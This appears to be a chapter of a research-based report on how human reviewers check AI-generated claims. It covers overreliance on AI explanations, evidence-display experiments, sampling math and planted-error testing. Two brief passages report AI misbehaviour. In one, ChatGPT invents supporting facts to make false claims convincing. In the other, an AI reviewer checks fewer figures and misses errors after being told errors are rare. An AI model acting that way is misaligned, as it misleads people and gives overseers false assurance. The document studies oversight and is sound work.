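People shown a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Those who weren't misled had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A close reader could catch this without looking anything up, but most wrong explanations don't contradict themselves so clearly.

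Showing people the paragraphs along with the explanation did not solve the problem. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, their accuracy was 11 points lower than that of people who had only the paragraphs, even though they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and so were apparently reading both. With 16 people in each group, the gap could be partly chance.

Passages have their own weakness, because the right one may be missing. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5 per cent of the claims. When evidence was missing, both ChatGPT's explanations and the people who relied on the paragraphs were right less often.

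### Measuring overreliance

The nearly equal scores of 74 and 73 per cent show why overall accuracy is a poor test of a checking tool. A better test of overreliance looks only at the claims the tool gets wrong, and compares people who used the tool with people who worked alone:

*O* = *A*<sub>alone</sub> − *A*<sub>tool</sub>

Here *A* is each group's accuracy on those claims. For ChatGPT's explanations, *O* is 49 − 35, or 14 percentage points. The comparison with people working alone matters because the claims a tool gets wrong are often hard for people too. The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, which means rejecting the tool's output when it is right. People with the explanation did this on 13 per cent of the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly.

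Some researchers instead compare how often people accept a tool's answers with how often the answers are right. This comparison can reveal overreliance but can't rule it out. If 70 out of 100 answers are right, a reviewer who accepts 87 must have accepted at least 17 wrong ones. But a reviewer who accepts exactly 70 could have accepted 40 right answers and all 30 wrong ones.

### Evidence without a verdict

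Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took a checker's output apart and tested the pieces. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The checker was another Gemini model, which worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into factual claims.
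2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, word for word, from the search results.
4. Explain whether the quotations support each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. Over the whole set, the checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and people working alone were right 75.1 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the checker was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

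A system that sends its doubtful cases to a person would send these 280, so the researchers concentrated on them. They gave ten groups, averaging 72 people each, different parts of the checker's output. These are the results for three of the groups:

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
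| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45 per cent follows from the other figures. The checker was right on 60.5 per cent of the sentences, so 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × *x* must equal 69.8, which makes *x* about 45. On the sentences the checker got wrong, its reasoning and verdicts therefore lowered people's accuracy by about 16 points, while the quotations and search results did not lower it.

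Search results shown with selected quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Search results without the quotations made almost no difference, although people spent the longest on them. People relied too much on a verdict shown with a confidence score but no evidence. A wrong verdict shown by itself also seemed to lower accuracy, but the drop was slightly too small to be statistically significant.

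Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence can help even when the checker has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because the quotations may still be sound. A checker can find the right page but misread it, and a person can then read it properly. They sorted the sentences by the final verdict, not by the quality of the quotations, so their measure doesn't test bad evidence separately.

Neither warnings nor a bonus stopped people from relying too much on the checker. People saw warnings in several places on the screen that the checker could mislead them, but they still followed it. In a separate round, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who was right at least 80 per cent of the time. People shown the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse where the checker was wrong than people working alone for the same bonus.

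The checker did not save time either, since every form of help made people slower. The benefit was in accuracy. When the researchers used the checker's verdict on sentences where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people on the rest, the combination was right 89.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 91.3 per cent when those people could see the search results and quotations, but they may have had more practice than the people in the earlier round. The researchers had also chosen the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

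In a later round with the same pool of people, practice had raised accuracy without help on the doubtful sentences to 74.1 per cent. Search results and quotations no longer raised it further, and the full output with a confidence score lowered it to 70.0 per cent. An organisation that tests a tool on new reviewers could therefore be wrong about its effect a few months later.

### The full source, passages or an explanation

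A reviewer doing a citation check already has the source and needs to find the relevant part. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of helping reviewers find it. An AI system had extracted details from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 of these details, about 30 per cent of which were wrong.

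One group had the full article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third had an AI-written explanation. The last two rows of the table are estimates from the published rates of accuracy and acceptance:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
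| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

If 30 per cent of the answers are wrong, the percentage of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is

(acceptance − accuracy + 30) / 2

The explanation group therefore missed (86.5 − 80.8 + 30) / 2, or just under 18, of every 30 wrong answers. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but the drop in the explanation group's catch rate was too large for that. The group accepted nearly all the right answers, which offset most of the missed errors in its overall accuracy. For someone reviewing a report for errors, accepting more right answers would not make up for missing wrong ones.

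People in all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements and reported similar trust in the material they had been shown. However, the explanation raised their trust in the system that had produced the answers, from 4.1 out of 7 with the full article to 5.4.

The design put explanations at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its output sometimes included objections anyway. Participants, however, were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result is a reason to be wary of tools that defend a report, but a checker designed to look for faults might do better.

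For short facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with the explanation. They also did better than people with the three paragraphs, but that gap was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis.

One of the summaries concerned the capercaillie, a large grouse. The article reported that feeding its predators had cut attacks on nests from 53 to 22 per cent, but the wrong answer was that breeding success had risen by 35 per cent. Three paragraphs of the article may be enough to reject that answer, but they may not be enough to confirm a list of every threat to the bird, because one of the threats could be mentioned elsewhere. Reviewers of AI research reports have the same difficulty with sentences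 that summarise a whole paper, so the tool should make it easy to open the source for those sentences.

### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation makes people too trusting, a tool could give them both sides. In the ChatGPT experiment, showing both sides raised accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent when the single explanation was wrong, but reduced it from 87 to 73 per cent when it was right. The pair of explanations was no better than the Wikipedia paragraphs in either case. Si and colleagues found that people mostly chose whichever side seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT could make a false claim convincing by inventing a supporting fact.

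Jain and colleagues showed people two complete outputs from their checker, one for each verdict. This group's overall accuracy was 64.9 per cent, the lowest of the ten groups but not significantly lower than that of people working alone. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have stopped reading it.

Both sides may be more useful to people who can't check an answer at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates AI answers to very difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each group, and their published scores imply these catch rates:

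| What people saw with the answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | about 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | about 42% |
| The AI model's full reasoning | 60.4% | about 45% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | about 53% |

People who saw the full reasoning were as accurate as people who saw arguments on both sides. Those who saw the reasoning accepted more answers, both right and wrong, while those who saw both sides were better at spotting wrong answers. With so few people, gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

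Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was lowest, at 40.9 per cent, for people who saw arguments for and against, and highest, at 47.3 per cent, for people who saw no explanation. People who saw no explanation caught more wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument, but they also accepted fewer right answers, which raised the share of their accepted answers that were wrong. A buyer comparing two checking tools would need to know which of these measures each developer used.

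### Two likely answers or smaller questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared two other kinds of help on 191 questions about science, long texts, facts and deceptive behaviour. They picked questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had little confidence. Their participants, recruited online, were not specialists, and many of the questions were far too hard for them.

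One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. This raised people's accuracy on the 122 questions in the final test from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent. People gained 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. They tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

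For the other group, the model split each question into smaller ones, nearly nine on average, and gave people the ones it was least sure about to answer. It then combined the answers into a final one. This helped with questions that divide neatly, with gains of 10 points on factual searches and 25 on long texts. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points, but only about 15 of the 191 questions were of this kind.

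The method made no difference on the deception task, in which people had to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. This was because the model's questions could miss the behaviour being judged. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about the gardening advice and none about the system's behaviour. A tool that splits up the Marlow Institute's sentence in the same way might check the 40 per cent, the 12 countries and the date, but not whether breakfasts caused the fall in absence.

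Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied less on the model when they answered smaller questions because they did not see its answers. But in describing their method, they write that people did see the model's proposed answers. Until they clear this up, the experiment can't show whether hiding the answers reduced people's reliance on the model.

### Whether people open the evidence

Evidence helps only if people look at it. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, mention an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of the links in an AI system's answers only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In their own experiment, the source documents were on the same screen, one click away. The 208 participants saw a claim with an AI verdict and a certainty score, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or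 of the model's uncertainty.

People rated the documents as the most useful information, with or without an explanation and whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the experiment, explanations did not increase overreliance. This appears to contradict the other results, but the group without explanations still saw a verdict and a score, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding an explanation to them.

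In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues set no time limit and asked participants to decide whether a claim was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers had to set a five-minute limit and change the question to make them pay attention to it. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources so that familiar names wouldn't influence people, but participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were. A real tool should show the names, since a reviewer needs them for a source check.

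It may also matter who does the searching. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. Some had no search results, some had three results from Google, and some ran a search themselves:

| Type of answer | No results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Small error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
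| Large error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered people's belief in wrong answers, but only their own search raised their belief in correct ones. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people distrust a system that supplies evidence for its own answer. Even after searching, people gave answers with small errors an average rating above the middle of the scale. One of these answers correctly described what happens to swallowed gum, but wrongly added that it often blocks the intestines.

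These searches worked better than the ones that strengthened belief in false news, probably because the conditions were easier. The questions covered common misconceptions, and about 91 per cent of the results included a correct answer. The search box also came with a query filled in, so people didn't need to copy the AI's wording. A checking tool could do the same by suggesting a neutral query for each claim.

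### Checking court files with cited recommendations

The best results for a tool that gives verdicts come from a study of legal review. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment for the company that sued. Staff must first confirm that the paperwork meets the legal requirements, and at the Superior Court of Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. It found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 32 per cent had errors that the company should have had to correct first.

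Their tool retrieves the relevant pages of a case and has GPT-4.1 copy the quotations and tables that bear on each requirement. A program then looks for these in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", only after this check, with an explanation that cites the remaining quotations. The user can click a citation to see the page, usually with the passage highlighted.

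The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases against the same seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. These are the percentages of correct decisions:

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment recent enough to sue | 78 | 88 | 87 |
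| Amount of the debt | 86 | 95 | 94 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 92 | 89 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88 | 93 | 92 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 98 | 96 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90 | 91 | 93 |

On average, the tool raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9 per cent. Students with the tool did better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but mostly by one or two points. Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant. The tool's advantage over unaided students was largest where they had to search many pages for a particular fact.

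Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For the five requirements with at least one defect, the published rates imply that the tool reduced false alarms from about 128 to 70 and missed defects from about 22 to 14. Six of the eight additional defects caught were on one requirement, whether the request matched the complaint, and students also raised more false alarms on that requirement. The study is therefore better evidence that the tool stopped students from rejecting sound cases than that it helped them find defective ones.

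Students with the tool still relied on it too much in some cases. The researchers compared how often each group made the right decision on cases where the tool's recommendation was wrong. Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they were right slightly less often than students who had not seen the recommendation.

### Why the results differ

DeepMind's checker and the legal tool both gave verdicts with reasons and quotations, but only the legal tool clearly helped. The most likely explanation is that it was right far more often. Suppose a tool is right on a share *p* of claims, and people are right at a rate *a* when the tool is right and *b* when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

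*A* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

In the DeepMind experiment, *a* was 79.3 per cent and *b* was 64.0 per cent for people who saw only search results and quotations. For people who also saw reasoning and verdicts, *a* was about 86 per cent and *b* about 45 per cent. The two kinds of help give the same overall accuracy when *p* is about 0.74. The same calculation for ChatGPT's explanations and the Wikipedia paragraphs gives about 0.70.

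DeepMind's checker was right on only 60.5 per cent of the doubtful sentences, so people did worse with its verdicts than with the evidence alone. The legal tool was right on 87 to 98 per cent of decisions, depending on the requirement. The calculation is rough, because people may trust a better tool more and so catch even fewer of its mistakes. But it fits DeepMind's finding that some other forms of help did better than evidence alone on sentences where the checker was more confident.

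Overall accuracy may also be the wrong goal. Whatever the value of *p*, people who saw DeepMind's verdicts were wrong in about 55 per cent of the cases the checker got wrong, compared with 36 per cent for people who saw only the evidence. If one missed error could ruin a report, the reviewer may prefer to see only the evidence, even if the tool is usually right.

Another difference is how easily people could test the verdict. A law student who saw the date of a last payment could open the highlighted page and confirm it in seconds. All the evidence was in a file of about 55 pages, and a program had already confirmed that the quotations were real. On the open web, a real quotation can still come from an unreliable page or leave out a qualification that appears two paragraphs later. With the entrance exam problems, people had nothing to check the answers against.

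The effect of expertise is less certain. The law students had legal knowledge and training in the task, while most of the other experiments used members of the public. DeepMind's raters stopped benefiting from evidence as they gained practice, but the DeepFact specialists benefited greatly from verdicts with reasons, perhaps because they knew enough to judge the reasons and had already recorded their own answers. None of these experiments compared experts and beginners using the same tool.

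The legal study also had no group that saw the quotations without the recommendations, so it is unclear whether most of the benefit came from the quotations, as it did in the DeepMind experiment, or whether the recommendations saved most of the time.

### Designing the screen

For the Marlow sentence, these results favour a tool that shows the claim next to the institute's own words on page 14, where the institute reports the 40 per cent fall for 8 countries. The tool should name the source and link to the full page, so the reviewer can check the surrounding text for qualifications. If it finds no relevant passage, it should make that clear and list the searches it tried, because an explanation written without the necessary evidence is more likely to be wrong.

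The tool could then hide its verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first. Deciding first takes longer than reading a verdict, and in Fang and colleagues' survey of peer reviewers, 87.7 per cent named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. Even so, the reviewers mainly asked for help with finding and weighing evidence, and few wanted a tool to take over the whole check.

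Reviewers may also focus their caution on false alarms rather than missed errors. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a citation-checking tool that 11 people tried on a manuscript. They were wary of accepting "Support" verdicts without review, but they were firmest about rechecking "Not Supported" verdicts. Rechecking the "Not Supported" verdicts removes false alarms, but the errors the tool missed are among the claims it marked "Support".

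## How to divide review time as reports multiply

A well-designed screen makes each check quicker, but a reviewer who receives reports faster than they can check them still has to leave most claims unchecked. They can choose which claims to skip, or they can rush more as the queue grows. Software companies' records of who reviewed what give some idea of what happens when AI raises output faster than a company adds reviewers.

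### When code outgrew its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. Output per developer doubled after ten months.

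By then, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The kind of review changed too:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
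| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the first column holds for early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed had grown about ninefold by April 2026. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to start fixing a bug than to start a new feature. But these measures capture only faults that somebody noticed, and they miss service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company accepted a fairly steady share of pull requests, but that is weak evidence of quality when automated reviewers do more of the approving.

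Errors in AI research reports would be even harder to notice than errors in code. Faulty code may crash or fail a test, but a report that gives the number of countries as 12 instead of 8 looks the same as a correct one. Deloitte delivered its report to the Australian government seven weeks before the first press enquiry about the invented book, and a count of withdrawn reports would have shown no problem during that time.

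This was one company with generous AI budgets, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers some evidence from open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

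Automated review doesn't remove the problem of volume, according to the survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). When an AI system had commented on a code change, 89 per cent of developers checked whether its comments were valid, which itself takes time. Only 25 per cent used AI to decide which changes deserved most attention.

### What a random sample can do

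A reviewer who can't check everything can draw claims at random. Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong and *s* the reviewer's catch rate on the wrong claims they check. Each draw then turns up an error with probability *ps* and turns up nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. The chance that *n* draws all turn up nothing is (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one error is about

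*P* = 1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a report has 200 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the reviewer checks 30 and catches 80 per cent of the errors among them. Then *ps* is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, and *P*, the chance of catching at least one error, is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or 71 per cent. The formula treats the draws as independent, but the reviewer never checks the same claim twice, so the exact figure is slightly higher, at 73 per cent.

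The reviewer catches *nps* errors on average, which is only 1.2. Checking the sample has a good chance of showing that the report is faulty, but on average it leaves 8.8 of the 10 errors in place. It can therefore give the reviewer grounds to reject a bad report, but it isn't enough to correct all its errors.

The result depends heavily on both *p* and *s*. These figures are all for a sample of 30 claims from 200:

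| Wrong claims | Reviewer's catch rate | Chance of catching at least one | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 71% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30% | 36% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 80% | 21% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 30% | 9% | 0.09 |

A catch rate of 80 per cent is optimistic. The DeepFact specialists caught between 53 and 73 per cent of planted errors when they worked alone. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, a rate similar to that of medical peer reviewers.

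### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the reviewer checks 30 random claims and finds no errors. If they never miss an error (*s* = 1), the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰, where *p* is the report's error rate. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the error rate could still be that high. For a sample of *n* claims, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which gives 10 per cent here. A report with 200 claims could therefore still contain about 20 errors after a clean sample of 30.

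Because reviewers miss some errors, the limit is about 3/(*ns*), where *s* is the share of errors they catch. For a sample of 30 and a catch rate of 30 per cent, it is 3/(30 × 0.3), or 33 per cent. A clean sample from a hurried reader is therefore weak evidence that the report is accurate, because a third of it could still be wrong.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same reasoning to work out when someone could stop checking AI drafts altogether. In Lijo's model, a draft contains at most one error. If there is an error, finding it takes *κ* minutes on average and repairing it takes *R* minutes, while missing it costs *c* minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is above

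*q* = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

If it takes 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to repair it, and 600 are lost if it gets through, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, a reviewer would have to find about 350 drafts in a row free of errors before being confident that the error rate was that low.

The model also implies that a better AI system can make review faster without making the finished work more accurate, because a well-informed reviewer keeps checking until the remaining risk reaches the threshold, whether the draft started out good or bad. Further improvements in drafts make the finished work more accurate only when the risk in those drafts is already below the threshold.

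Long reports are far from that point. For a report with 200 claims to have less than a 0.85 per cent risk of containing an error, each claim could have at most about a 1 in 23,500 chance of being wrong, assuming errors are independent. Some errors waste far less than ten hours and don't justify the same effort.

### Choosing claims by importance or risk

Random sampling doesn't take into account how the report will be used. If a decision about school breakfasts rests on 10 of the 200 claims, a random sample of 30 will include only one or two of them on average, so the reviewer should check all ten directly. But if all ten pass, the reviewer has learned little about the other 190, because an AI system may get its headline figures right and make more mistakes elsewhere.

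A reviewer finds more errors by choosing claims that look risky. If 20 per cent of the risky claims are wrong, checking 30 of them with a catch rate of 80 per cent will find 4.8 errors on average, compared with 1.2 in the random sample. But the reviewer can't use the result to estimate the error rate of the whole report.

If an AI checker flags claims for review, the reviewer also needs to check some that it didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of reviewing payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In one, staff reviewed only the cases that an AI system flagged. In the other, they also gave some unflagged cases an ordinary review, which made the outcome less dependent on the AI system. When the system flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target with the first method and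 25 with the second. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27.

A reviewer can get both benefits by checking the decisive or risky claims, along with a few claims chosen at random, as long as they record the two sets of results separately.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

So far, *s* has stayed the same as errors become rarer. But people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In a 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

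The same thing happens with email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants do simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that removes most attacks makes people worse at spotting the rest. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes could likewise make reviewers worse at spotting the mistakes that remain in its reports.

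Experiments with news headlines are closer to checking claims. In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) randomly assigned people to a feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. People made more mistakes on the rarer kind, and made those mistakes faster. After many true headlines, they were more likely to mistake a false one for true. A later paper on this research, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, also reports a replication with a financial incentive.

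The effect seems to come from people's expectations. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before saying one was present (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change (*g* = 0.13). Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true average may be less extreme.

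The effect may be weaker in report review. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which kept reminding them that targets were rare. Reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly, so Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that laboratory figures could overstate the problem for them. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start to see the rare category where it doesn't exist. A reviewer who did the same would raise more false alarms.

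Speed also matters. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses happened because people pressed the "nothing there" button too quickly. They often caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. A reviewer can also go back over a report, but only if there is time before the next one is due.

But a particular kind of error can be rare even when errors are common overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who finds dead links every day could still miss a rarer error, such as a number taken from the wrong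 row.

None of these experiments had people compare a long report with its sources. The effect is probably weakest when a reviewer has to open the source and copy out the passage that supports the claim, because the comparison then depends less on what they expect to find. It is probably stronger when they read closely or decide whether a claim needs checking.

An experiment supports the second point, although it tested only AI reviewers, not people. Lijo had an AI model check business briefs with nine figures each, and 30 per cent of the briefs contained an error. When the model had this information, it checked every figure and missed nothing. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 per cent, it checked about seven fewer figures on average and let an error through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, so all the misses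 came from checking less.

### Planted errors as a routine test

A reviewer's *s* is hard to guess, but an organisation can measure it by planting known errors. Airports already do this with a system that many countries require, which adds the image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of an ordinary bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners who detect it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

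For reports, a colleague could alter some claims in the reviewer's copy and keep a list of the changes. The reviewer would know the copy contains planted errors but not where, and the colleague would restore the original wording before anyone used the report. If the reviewer checks 20 altered claims and catches 12, the estimate of *s* is 60 per cent. This is still rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 39 to 78 per cent. After four weeks at the same rate, with 48 of 80 caught, the interval narrows to about 49 to 70 per cent.

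A reviewer who knows *s* can estimate the total number of real errors in a sample, including those they missed. If they find 3 real errors in 100 randomly chosen claims and their catch rate is 60 per cent, the best estimate of the total is 3/0.6, or 5.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10 per cent of the displays contained one. Mixing in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Planted errors should therefore resemble the ones that AI systems make, such as two swapped numbers from the same source rather than an absurd figure.

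The evidence that planting errors improves reviewers' performance is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners didn't detect more cancers when test cases were inserted than when two people screened each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. The stronger reason to plant errors is to measure how much a reviewer misses.

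An organisation can test its checking tools in the same way. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. In the study of messages to patients, by contrast, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. This is a reason to spend some human time checking what a report leaves out.

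Tools vary so much that an organisation should test them on its own kind of material. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. The best system for astrophysics caught about 71 per cent of the errors there, and a different system was best for machine learning, where it caught about 81 per cent. Two systems built for reviewing machine learning papers caught less than 3 per cent in either field.

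These tests should also count false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) caught 60 per cent of 90 errors planted in published AI papers. In a separate test, people examined 316 mistakes it had flagged and confirmed that 83 per cent were real.

### One reviewer's week

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours to check 20 reports of 200 claims each, or two hours per report. That is realistic for some kinds of work. Lijo notes that experts spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing each AI output in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, although those outputs weren't necessarily long research reports.

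The plan below is an inference from the evidence, and nobody has tested it. All the times are assumptions.

| Task | Minutes per report | Total for 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Read the results of an automatic link check | 3 | 1 h |
| Check the citations of 4 random claims | 20 | 6 h 40 min |
| Check 1 claim with a planted error, mixed in with the others | 5 | 1 h 40 min |
| Choose 8 decisive claims | 10 | 3 h 20 min |
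| Look up 3 unfamiliar publishers | 4 | 1 h 20 min |
| Check the citations of the 8 decisive claims | 40 | 13 h 20 min |
| Do 1 claim search | 15 | 5 h |
| Read the conclusions closely | 12 | 4 h |
| Recheck failures and write up the result | 11 | 3 h 40 min |

A program can test the links, where a reviewer's judgement adds little. The decisive claims are those that would change the reader's decision if they were wrong. For the breakfast report, they would include the size of the fall in absence and the claim that breakfasts caused it. The reviewer should search for the most important of these claims, using a query in their own words. During the close reading, the reviewer compares the conclusions with the evidence in the body of the report and asks what is missing.

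Citation checks get half of the week because the audits found so many working links to pages that didn't support the claim. Five minutes per check may be too little, because the DeepFact specialists needed about 17 minutes per claim on their first pass. At that speed, the 12 citation checks would take almost three and a half hours per report. If checks take this long, the reviewer should check fewer claims instead of rushing all of them.

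The reviewer checks the random claims early because a bad result can save the rest of the two hours. A workable rule is to return a report if a decisive claim fails, a cited source doesn't exist, or the random sample goes badly. If one of the four random claims fails, the reviewer checks ten more at random and returns the report if any of those fail. The reviewer rechecks each failure to avoid returning a report over a false alarm.

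If checks catch 60 per cent of errors, the random part of this rule would send back about 74 per cent of reports in which half the claims are wrong, but only 3 per cent of those in which one claim in twenty is wrong. Four claims are too few to judge a fairly good report. But the week's 80 random claims would have a 91 per cent chance of revealing at least one error if 5 per cent of claims were wrong, so reviewers can use them to tell whether the system that writes the reports is getting better or worse.

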